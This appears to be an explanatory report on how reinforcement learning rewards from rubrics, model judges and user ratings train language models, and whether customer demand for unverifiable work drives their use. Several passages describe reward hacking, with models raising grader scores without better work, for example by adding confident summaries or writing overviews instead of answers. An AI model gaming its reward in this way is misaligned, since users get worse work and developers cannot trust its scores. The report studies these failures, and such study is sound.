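# Commercial demand and the use of rubric graders, model judges and user ratings to train AI models

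## How rewards train a language model, and what makes a task unverifiable

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then usually on example answers for it to imitate, and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, each attempt gets a score for how good it was, called the reward, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A program can compute the reward for a sum or a piece of code. But customers also pay for business advice, research reports and prose, which no program can fully mark. For this work, developers have begun to take rewards from lists of criteria, other language models and users. It is unclear whether customer demand pushes developers towards these rewards, and whether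 models can more easily learn to raise them without doing better work than they can with rewards computed by a program.

### One step of training

Much published work on reinforcement learning for language models uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) describes it as the workhorse for improving models' reasoning. In each step, the model writes several answers to every question in a batch. The answers differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. A reward function scores each answer, and GRPO converts the scores into "advantages", which measure how much better or worse an answer did than the other answers to the same question. It then adjusts the model so that the tokens of above-average answers become more probable and those of below-average answers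 less so. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero on 32 questions per step, with 16 answers to each, for 10,400 steps, and the model's score on a mathematics competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The conversion is short enough to do by hand:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

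Suppose the model writes four answers to one question and they receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5. The squared distances from the mean are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.05, or about 0.224.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.34 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
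| C | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.34 |

This standard deviation follows *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the number of answers. Dividing by one fewer gives 0.258 and slightly smaller advantages in the same order. In the basic version of GRPO, every token of answer D receives the same advantage of 1.34, whether it is part of the decisive step or a stray remark. A cap limits how much one update can change a token's probability, and an optional penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy of itself.

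Only relative scores within the group matter. Rewards of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 would give the same advantages, so the procedure reinforces answer D whether it is excellent or only the best of four poor ones. When all the answers earn the same reward, the model has nothing to learn from, and DAPO, a GRPO variant that *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews, discards questions on which no answer succeeds.

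Dividing by the standard deviation also has the side effect of giving extra weight to questions on which nearly all answers pass or nearly all fail, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. If 8 of 16 answers pass a test, each passing answer has an advantage of 1. If only one passes, its advantage is 3.87. This is useful when that answer is correct, but a wrong answer that passes by mistake is reinforced just as strongly. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division.

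The formula is the same whether the rewards come from a program, a person or another model. Training pushes the model toward whatever earns a higher reward, so the quality of the training depends on what the reward measures.

### What a program can check

A task is checkable if a program can test the result, such as a sum with a known answer or code with unit tests (small programs that run the code on set inputs and check the output). A task is unverifiable if no program can determine how good the result is, so a person or a model must judge it. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero only on checkable tasks. The model put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a box so that a program could compare it with the correct answer, and DeepSeek checked the model's code by running it on test cases.

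A task can have a right answer and still be hard to train on. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: everyone agrees which solutions are good, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. A task can have some of these properties and lack others. A new diet is easy to propose but would take years to test, so the evidence arrives too late to serve as a reward. For similar reasons, the online essay *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* objects to treating "hard to verify" as one natural category. A reader's comment on the essay predicts that AI will take over tasks that are merely expensive to verify much sooner than other hard-to-verify tasks.

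Code can pass automated tests without being good enough for a project to adopt. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research group METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 code changes written by AI agents. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had in fact adopted. Some of the rejected code failed to fix the problem or broke something elsewhere, which fuller tests could catch. Other code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which is much harder to test for. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt without feedback, so the proportion may well differ for newer models.

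The tests used to grade code are often flawed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, looked for tests that check too little of the requested feature and so let incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers named this as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the company's AI agents for 4.1%. Tests can also be so strict that they reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports this problem in 35.5% of 138 tasks that one of the company's models did not solve consistently.

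Code with incomplete tests still counts as checkable, because a program produces the score. The label describes only how the score is produced, so a checkable score may still fit the goal poorly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, makes the same distinction, noting that a model can exploit a verifiable reward even though the reward is repeatable and takes little compute. One of its examples is F1, which measures the overlap between an answer and a reference answer and can reward the wrong stretch of text.

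Financial spreadsheets are hard to verify for a different reason, which is that their results depend on assumptions. A program can confirm that the totals in a company valuation add up, but it cannot determine whether sales will grow by 4% or 9% a year, and the valuation depends heavily on that figure. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) could mark final figures automatically because the finance experts who wrote its 101 tasks supplied the assumptions and worked out a solution to each task. A paying customer has no such solution to check against. Even so, fixed rules settle only 20 of the benchmark's 129 quality criteria. A language model judges the other 109, such as whether row labels are clear, and these include 11 of the 12 criteria in the highest band of importance.

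Not all of those 109 are matters of taste. For example, units may sit one, two or three cells away from their numbers, and a rule for every acceptable layout would be laborious to write. Poeltl and colleagues also gave every agent a written house style, so some choices that would have been matters of preference could be judged by whether they followed it. Whether a task can be verified therefore depends partly on the effort someone puts in beforehand. Wei makes the same point about answer keys and thorough test cases, which speed up tedious checking.

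Effort of that kind helps less with a legal memo, because more than one conclusion may be defensible. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal writing, cites a study of 15 scripts from a German practice exam. Fifteen or sixteen graders marked each script using the same sample solution, and the highest and lowest marks for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. German examination law also forbids graders to mark a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong. A program could confirm that the cases in a memo exist and that the quotations are accurate, but it could not weigh the argument. Nagl does not claim that findings about exams apply to memos, though a client memo will seldom come with a sample solution.

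Disagreement of this size does not make legal quality arbitrary. When 17 American law professors marked the same essays in 1968, the reliability of a single professor's marks was 0.58, where 1 is perfect, and that of the average of all 17 was 0.96. Averaging many readers' marks can give a stable verdict where no program gives one, though that verdict may still be wrong.

A short story is the clearest example of an unverifiable task. A program can count the words and confirm that the story includes a lighthouse, if the customer asked for one, but it can check little else. Wolfe's overview of the field, *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, gives creative writing as an example of work where verifiable rewards are difficult to apply, and *DeepSeek-R1* names writing as a task for which dependable rewards are hard to construct.

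In many business tasks, a program can check only part of the work. In a reply to a customer's complaint, it can check the refund and the order number but not whether the explanation will satisfy the customer. In a research report, it can test whether the links open but not whether the synthesis is fair. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei study of models that answer questions about images, calls such tasks partially verifiable. It treats checkability as a property of each criterion rather than of the whole task, so a program tests what it can and a language model judges the rest. On this view, a task is unverifiable to the extent that a program cannot check what the customer is paying for.

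### Rewards that rest on judgement

A developer needs a judgement for that part, and one way to get it is with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that an answer should meet or avoid, usually written for one prompt. For the memo, one criterion might be that it identifies the deadline for bringing a claim. A rubric grader is a language model that decides which criteria an answer meets, and the weights help turn those decisions into a reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a checkable reward is the special case of a rubric with a single criterion that a program tests. Rubrics can also work alongside checks, and the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes both uses.

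A model judge is a language model that scores or compares whole answers without a list of criteria for the particular task. It may be a general-purpose model that scores each answer from 1 to 10, or a reward model, which developers train to predict which of two answers people would prefer. A user rating is a reward based on the reactions of people who use the product. Users give a thumbs up or down, or the developer infers the rating from what they do next, such as asking the same question again.

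Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the intended task better. Yu and colleagues explain that grading errors matter more in training than in testing, because errors in a test add noise to a fixed set of answers, while a systematic error in training becomes an incentive. In the worked step with four answers, a lenient grader that adds 0.3 to every reward does no harm, because the advantages stay the same. If it adds 0.3 only to answer A, because A ends with a confident summary, A's advantage rises from −1.34 to −0.51 and that of the better answer B falls from −0.45 to −1.18. The model now learns to avoid B more strongly than A. Over thousands of steps with this grading error, the model will learn to write confident summaries.

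Coverage is the share of wanted task types for which a developer has a usable reward. Robustness is how well a reward keeps tracking real quality as a model is trained to increase it. A developer who trains only on mathematics problems with known answers has a fairly robust reward but little coverage. A developer who has a model judge give marks out of ten can score almost any task, but doesn't yet know how long those marks will reflect real quality during training.

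### The argument in five premises

The case that customer demand changes how developers train their models runs as follows:

1. Much of the work that customers want is unverifiable.
2. Training on checkable tasks alone does not supply that work.
3. Rewards from rubrics, model judges and user ratings can supply it.
4. These rewards are easier to exploit than checks.
5. Developers adopt them because customers want the work.

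If all five hold, demand moves training towards rewards that are easier to exploit.

Developers and researchers have stated parts of this argument. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that rule-based training left R1-Zero limited at writing, and that a reward from a model becomes easier to exploit as training continues. Gunjal and colleagues present rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning beyond checkable tasks. Premise 4 is a comparison, so it can be true even though models also exploit checks. Premise 5 is about motive, so examples of developers using rubrics are not enough to establish it. Wolfe describes earlier training methods that based the reward on a written list of safety rules. A developer who adopted written criteria for safety would also have moved towards rewards that rest on judgement, but not because of customers.

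## What customers ask for, and whether checkable training supplies it

Premise 1 is that much of the work customers want is unverifiable. Whether that is true depends partly on what you count. Most people who use chatbots want writing, information and advice. But Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, owes much of its recent growth to code, which programs can largely check.

### What people use chatbots for

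*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) examines the use of OpenAI's chatbot, which had 700 million weekly users by July 2025. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025, took one message from each, and had a language model sort the messages by topic so that nobody had to read them. The model classified nearly 80% of the messages as practical guidance, seeking information or writing.

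According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, about 29% of use was practical guidance, meaning help fitted to the user, such as a workout plan or tutoring. Seeking information, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon, made up 24%, and writing another 24%. Only 4.2% of messages concerned computer programming.

In June 2025, 27% of the messages were about work, down from 47% a year earlier, although the number of work messages more than tripled to 716 million a day. Writing made up 40% of the work messages, or about 286 million a day. Programming messages, whether for work or not, came to roughly 110 million a day, if their 4.2% share of all messages held that month. The sample covers individuals, many of whom pay nothing, and excludes OpenAI's business and school plans, so it is better evidence of what people want than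 of what firms will pay for.

Claude's users are more technical, but code still makes up a minority of their ordinary conversations. For the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by their main output. The figures cover the chat product and Cowork, an agent that carries out office tasks in a user's files and applications. The most common outputs were explanations (17% of conversations), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Conversational answers and written documents each made up about a third of the total, and code and other technical work about a sixth. In conversations about work, the most common outputs were documents and reports (20%), explanations (9%) and email drafts (7%).

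Those shares leave out Claude Code, the company's coding agent, so they understate how much coding people do with Claude. Earlier editions of the index also gave higher figures. The Decoder reported that coding made up 35% of use on Claude's website in February 2026 and was shifting from the website to the API, the interface other software uses to send requests to the model. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, which covered an edition before that, put coding at 44% of API traffic. Some customers moved to another product, and the June edition sorted conversations by a new method, so the drop from 35% to a sixth is not evidence that customers lost interest in code.

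ChatGPT's mix of uses matters more than Claude's if demand is measured by number of users. EMARKETER forecasts in *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* that 30% of American internet users will use ChatGPT weekly in 2026 and 5.4% will use Claude.

### How much of that work a program can check

A request for information often has a right answer, so a program can grade the response against an answer prepared in advance. Advice is harder to grade. A program can confirm that a workout plan has four sessions a week, but it may take months to learn whether the plan suits someone with a bad knee. Tutoring combines the two, since a program can check the solution to an equation but not whether the pupil now understands it.

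Programs can partly check many writing tasks. About two-thirds of the writing messages in the ChatGPT sample asked for changes to text that the user supplied, such as an edit or a translation, so a program can compare the result with the original. It can test whether the new version keeps every name and figure and is under 200 words, but not whether it reads better, which is usually why the user asked.

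Research synthesis lies in between. *DRACO* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 research tasks based on requests users made to Perplexity, the AI search company where most of the team worked. Twenty-six experts, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, helped write a rubric for each task. The rubrics averaged 39.3 criteria, of which 20.5 covered factual accuracy, 8.6 the breadth and depth of analysis, 5.6 presentation, and 4.8 citations.

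Facts and citations make up about 64% of the criteria, but a program could check all of these only under favourable conditions. Someone has to establish the facts first, and even with a language model's help, an expert took 45 to 60 minutes to produce a first draft of each rubric. An answer may also state a fact in many ways, and Zhong and colleagues used a language model to judge every criterion, including the factual ones. They had also made the requests more specific and discarded those on which experts would disagree about what a good answer was, so an ordinary customer's request is probably harder to check than theirs.

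For business tasks, the spreadsheet benchmark of Poeltl and colleagues suggests a share of about a sixth. Code is at the high end of the range, although METR's review showed how much code tests can miss. The last column of the table is a rough estimate based on these studies and examples.

| Kind of work | What a program can check | What needs a person or a model | Checkable part |
|---|---|---|---|
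| Coding | Whether the code runs and passes tests | Readability, fit with the project | Most of whether it works, little of whether it is well made |
| Research synthesis | Figures, dates and sources, given an answer key | Which findings matter, whether the account is fair | At most two-thirds |
| Business tasks | Totals, formats, links between cells | Assumptions, clarity, choice of method | About a sixth |
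| Advice | Facts stated along the way | Whether the advice suits the person | Small |
| Writing | Length, required content, spelling | Style, tone, whether it persuades | Small |

Practical guidance and writing make up about 53% of ChatGPT use, and by this estimate they are mostly unverifiable. The share of such use may be as high as two-thirds in Claude's chat and Cowork products, though a program could check some of the facts in the explanations. Premise 1 therefore holds for users and for messages.

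### Coding and revenue

Developers' spending gives a different picture of demand from users' messages. In October 2026, Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies file before selling shares to the public. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) credits Claude Code with starting the surge and says Anthropic and its rivals are still looking for a much bigger market beyond coding.

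Claude Code's sales give some idea of how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from coding. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, they were running at over $2.5 billion a year in February 2026, when the company as a whole was running at $14 billion. That is about 18%. Coding's true share was probably higher, because many customers write code with Claude through the API, and their payments don't count as Claude Code sales. Some people also use Claude Code for other work, such as writing blog posts, which lowers coding's share slightly.

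Code also brings in more revenue than a count of conversations would suggest. In the first half of 2026, 83% of Anthropic's revenue depended on how much customers used the models, which the company mostly measures in tokens. In the work conversations that the June index covers, building an app took more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while an explanation took about a fifth of the median. At the same price per token, one app would bring in at least 15 times as much as one explanation. At firms on Anthropic's enterprise plan, employees who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*).

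Five customers accounted for about 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). What those five want from the models could matter more to the company than what millions of individual users want.

All this is a serious objection to the argument. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* attributes the company's steady stream of business customers to its early focus on training models for coding. If so, in the best-documented case of a developer pursuing revenue, that pursuit led it towards checkable tasks, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right.

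The objection does not refute premise 1, which doesn't require most paid work to be unverifiable. Even coding customers want some qualities, such as readability, that tests don't measure. But the objection does show that demand encourages developers to work on checkable tasks that already earn money as well as unverifiable tasks that they hope will earn more.

Anthropic has reasons to hope that demand will keep growing. The analyst Henry Blodget, cited in The Irish Times, calculated that its monthly revenue growth fell from 88% in February to 4% in September. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and the company's other products is close to saturation, although revenue still rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $16.8 billion in the third. Rijo reports that the filing describes early adoption of Cowork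 as faster than that of Claude Code at the same stage. The filing was written to sell shares, and the comparison is of adoption rather than revenue, but it suggests where the company expects to find new customers. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. According to Fried, that was less than 0.1% of their total expenses in the third quarter.

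The figure of $75 a month is harder to interpret. Office workers may spend little because they don't much want what the models offer. Or they may want it but find the results too poor to rely on, which would mean there is unmet demand for models that do unverifiable work better. They may instead be satisfied but use few tokens, since a good email takes far fewer than a working app. Each explanation would give the company a different reason to change its training or leave it alone.

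Customer demand is not the only reason developers invest in coding. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to have AI speed up the development of better AI, a race the company believes it must win to keep up with its rivals. A developer with that plan would want models good at code even if nobody bought them.

### How well models do paid work

Premise 2 is that training on checkable tasks alone does not make a model good at work that can't be checked. It would be false if a model trained only on mathematics and programming also became a good adviser and writer. Some carry-over is plausible, because a model that learns to fix code has to plan, use tools and notice its own errors, all of which help with a market report. It is unclear how much these skills help when the customer also wants good judgement about what to put in the report.

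Several tests measure how well models do paid work, and they differ in who judges the work. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI collected tasks from 44 occupations and asked experienced professionals to compare the models' work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The comparisons take a long time, but the professionals can notice qualities that nobody thought to write down.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on freelance projects that clients paid for. The score is the share of projects on which judges rate the agent's result at least as good as the human professional's. The best initial score was 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

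APEX-Agents uses rubrics to grade agents on tasks from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. The tasks would take a professional several hours, and agents complete them with documents, spreadsheets and other office tools. In late September 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the leaderboard in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* with 75.5% (±4.7 points), and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5%. On a similar test for accounting, the best score was 61.8%.

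Opus 5.5 thus scored 73.5% on one test of paid work and about 21% on another. Meeting a list of criteria is a different standard from matching a professional whom a client was willing to pay, but the projects also differ, and the settings might too, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the grading method alone. It is still a reason to be cautious about any single figure for how much professional work AI can do.

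These tests also cover a small part of the economy. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 benchmarks with a government list of 923 occupations and their 18,797 tasks. Only 924 of the tasks, about 5%, have at least five benchmark prompts, and they belong to just 208 of the occupations. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks that the benchmarks cover barely or not at all.

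Mercor sells expert-made data for training and testing AI, so it profits if developers conclude that they need more of it. Mercor also acknowledges that its figures have limits. A list of 29 benchmarks will miss some existing tests. Mercor left out benchmarks that the best models have already mastered and limited the number in each field, mainly to keep software engineering and research from dominating. Many American working hours also go to physical jobs that a language model could not do. The number of untested occupations is therefore a poor guide to unmet demand for AI.

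In the map, 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics have at least one task that meets the threshold, compared with 12 of the 89 among healthcare practitioners. The benchmarks cover many of lawyers' tasks but hardly any of legal secretaries' tasks, although AI could affect both jobs to a similar degree. Tasks in occupations with a larger total wage bill are more likely to have benchmark prompts, which fits the idea that commercial value guides what gets tested. However, a benchmark is not a training reward, and developers may train on private tasks that no public list includes.

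### What could explain the rising scores

A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year suggests that models can learn unverifiable work, but it doesn't show which rewards taught them. Between one model and the next, a developer may change the text used in the first stage of training, the size of the model, the checkable tasks, the rubrics and the time the model spends on each answer. If scores rise after all of these have changed, skill from coding may have carried over, or rubric rewards may have taught the work directly.

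Scores can rise even without further training. Zhong and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a web search tool and the ability to run code, and it scored 59.8% on DRACO. Perplexity's research product, which used the same model within a more elaborate system for searching and assembling reports, scored 70.5%. Perplexity built both the product and the test, so it had an interest in that result. But the difference of almost 11 points came from the system around the model, and someone who saw only the two scores could easily mistake it for the effect of better training.

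If a developer trains a model with rubric rewards and then tests it with similar rubrics, the score may go up because the work has improved or because the model has learned what rubric graders tend to accept. Blind comparison by professionals reduces this uncertainty, though a confident tone or polished layout can sway professionals too.

Model rankings offer weak evidence about whether skill at coding carries over to banking and law. Four Claude models are in the top five on both Mercor's APEX-Agents and its software engineering test. Coding skill may have carried over, or Anthropic may have trained the models on both kinds of work. Versions of a model called Muse Spark take three of the top five places on Mercor's test of single written answers in fields such as consulting, law and medicine, but none is in the top five for software engineering. So the models with the best coding results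 do not always have the best results on professional questions, though Mercor may not have run every model on every test.

Strong performance may not carry over even between tests of the same checkable task. BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find obscure facts on the web, and Mercor extended it with new questions written by experts. GPT-6 Sol scored 89.4% on the original and 63.2% on the extended version, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 86.6% and 73.0%. The new questions may be harder, which could explain why both scores fell, but the models' ranking also reversed. A lead on a familiar test may therefore not hold when the questions change, let alone when the task changes from finding facts to giving advice.

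A direct test of premise 2 would train two copies of one model with the same amount of computing power, one only on checkable tasks and the other on a mixture. Professionals would then compare the copies' memos, reports and advice without knowing which copy wrote what. DeepSeek's R1-Zero comes closest to the first half of this experiment. Its training was rule-based and its writing was limited, which supports premise 2. But it is one model from early 2025, and a larger model with better initial training might apply more of what it learns from checkable tasks to other work.

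More recently, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). No model met that standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Benchmark scores evidently don't measure something that matters in this kind of work, and a developer who trained only towards such scores could miss it.

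The specific weaknesses also fit premise 2. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Deciding which finding matters most is the part of a research report that a program is least able to mark. Epoch's results cannot show that the choice of rewards caused these weaknesses, since nobody outside the companies knows exactly what each model trained on. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for any developer who wants a model to judge work that a program cannot.

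## Rubric rewards: turning a list of criteria into a training score

A rubric splits the grading of an answer into narrower questions. For example, a model grading medical advice checks whether the advice gives the right dose and whether it warns about side effects, rather than judging how good the advice is overall. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, rubrics emerged as a way to get nearly verifiable criteria for prompts without clearly verifiable answers.

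Premise 3 is that rewards like these can teach models to do work that training on checkable tasks does not. Researchers have tested rubric rewards on medical advice, research reports, office tasks and prose. Scores usually rose, but most came from another language model.

### The five steps

Training with a rubric starts with prompts, ideally like the ones customers send. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) took 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. Experts at Surge AI, a company that sells human-made training data, wrote 1,000 prompts from scratch for *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026).

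Next, an expert or a language model writes a rubric for each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues print one for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. An answer earns 5 points for using the right formula and 5 for recommending about 150 milliequivalents, a small part of the amount the formula gives. It earns 4 more for explaining why doctors correct the acidity only partly at first.

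The model in training then writes several answers to each prompt, and the rubric grader marks each criterion as met or unmet. Before grading office files, *Agent-R$^2$* (2026) turns documents and slides into images, and spreadsheets into both images and text that lists the values and formulas. A grader that could open and test the files itself would have been too slow for training.

In the fourth step, a formula combines the marks into one reward. Finally, GRPO uses the rewards to update the model. Partial credit helps the model learn from answers that meet only some of the criteria. If one answer meets 28 of 30 criteria and another meets 15, a reward given only for meeting all 30 would be zero for both, and the model would learn nothing from the difference.

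### Two formulas

HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025, gives some criteria positive weights and others negative ones. Its score is:

score = (weights of good points made − weights of faults committed) ÷ total positive weight

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to train a model that writes research reports. An answer with enough faults can score below zero.

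Gunjal and colleagues instead treat each avoided fault as an achievement and divide by the total of all the weights, ignoring minus signs:

score = (weights of good points made + weights of faults avoided) ÷ total absolute weight

Suppose someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache. A rubric for this question might list three good points and one fault to look for in an answer.

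| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination can cause serious bleeding | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | 3 | No | Yes |
| Suggests asking a pharmacist about another painkiller | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Falsely claims that taking ibuprofen with food removes the risk | −4 | No | Yes |

Under the first formula, A scores (5 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.70, and B scores (5 + 3 + 2 − 4) ÷ 10 = 0.60. Under the second, A also gets 4 points for avoiding the false claim. It scores 11 ÷ 14 = 0.79, and B scores 10 ÷ 14 = 0.71.

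| Scoring method | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| First formula | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Second formula | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| No penalty for the false claim | 0.70 | 1.00 |

Without the penalty the ranking flips, and training would make answers like B more likely.

With this rubric, GRPO gives every answer the same advantage under either formula. The second score equals (10 × the first score + 4) / 14, and GRPO cancels the added constant by subtracting the group's mean and the rescaling by dividing by the group's standard deviation. The choice of formula matters in Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because the gaps between answers are smaller under the second formula. It also matters if a developer keeps only answers above a fixed score. An empty answer scores 0 under the first formula and 0.29 under the second, because it makes no false claims.

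The size of the penalty matters more than the choice of formula. A beats B only because B's 4-point penalty exceeds the 3 points it gains for listing the signs of bleeding. With a 2-point penalty, B would score 0.80 and A 0.70 under the first formula.

The grader also has to detect the false claim. If it caught only half of such claims, B would average 0.80 and still beat A. A would score higher on average only if the grader caught more than three-quarters of them.

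Adding penalties to a rubric may not improve training. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics with and without penalties. It scored 63.2 on HealthBench with them and 66.2 without, a difference they attribute to graders' low accuracy on negative criteria. In a similar comparison by Gunjal and colleagues, both versions scored 37.2%. They suggest that a language model has trouble predicting which mistakes another model will make, so the penalties it writes may miss the faults that matter.

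Penalties may still be needed despite these results, because an average over thousands of conversations can rise even if a rare but dangerous claim becomes more common. *CARE* (2026) treats certain rules more strictly, setting the whole reward to zero if an answer breaks one of them. If the false claim broke such a rule, B would score 0 however many good points it made. But a grader's false alarm would also reduce a good answer's reward to zero.

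### Medical advice

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether a rubric works better than a single score. They built two training sets of about 20,000 prompts each, one for medicine and one for science. OpenAI models read a reference answer to each question and then wrote a rubric, with an average of 7.5 criteria. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using GPT-4o mini to grade its answers against the rubrics. For comparison, they trained other copies using a single score from 1 to 10 from the same grader.

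The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on plain marks on HealthBench, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. A smaller experiment to help separate the causes used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
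| Plain mark | 23.9% |
| Plain mark, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Generated rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Generated rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Compared with the plain mark, a reference answer alone added 7.8 points, a rubric alone added 8.1, and the two together added 12. Much of the benefit of the best rubrics may therefore come from the reference answers they are based on.

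For all three rubric rows, the grader read the whole list and gave one overall mark, a method Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation. In explicit aggregation, the grader marks each criterion separately and the second formula combines the marks. The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for faults to avoid.

Implicit aggregation did best overall, but nobody can see how the grader reached its mark, and qualities not on the list can influence that mark. With explicit aggregation, a developer can trace a low reward to the criterion that caused it, but someone has to choose the weights. The exact weights may not matter much, since the score rose slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%, when the researchers removed the importance labels from their rubrics.

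Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, but GPT-4o mini graded both the training and test answers. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning to satisfy that grader, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that models learn to exploit rubric graders. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more convincing, because answers are scored against an answer key.

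### Instructions with many conditions

Customers often attach conditions to a request, such as a length, a tone and points to include. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* turns those conditions into yes-or-no questions. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model about ten times the size of the one in training, wrote a checklist for each instruction and weighted each item from 0 to 100. The checklists were better when the model first read several answers of varying quality and listed how they could fail.

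The same model then scored each answer from 0 to 100 on every item. It did this 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores. If a program could also test an item, they averaged in the program's result.

One example shows why they combined the two. The instruction was to translate a greeting into Spanish, and one answer was gibberish in several languages. A model judge without a checklist gave that answer 100 out of 100, and so did the program. When the model judge used the checklist, it gave the answer 0.

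This method uses direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of GRPO. Before training starts, the model writes two answers to each instruction, and the checklist scores determine which is better. The researchers keep the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item. DPO then trains the model to make the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Because the pairs are fixed in advance, the model cannot keep adapting to the grader during training as it can with GRPO. Models still showed an early sign of reward hacking, sometimes writing an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, so the researchers added an item to every checklist that required a direct response.

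The study compared checklist training with training that used two reward models, a model judge without a checklist, and two other methods. Only checklist training improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all five benchmarks. On FollowBench, the share of instructions for which the model met every condition rose from 71.4% to 75.3%. On IFEval, where a program checks the conditions, the average rose from 77.3% to 78.6%, while training with either reward model lowered it to 76.0%.

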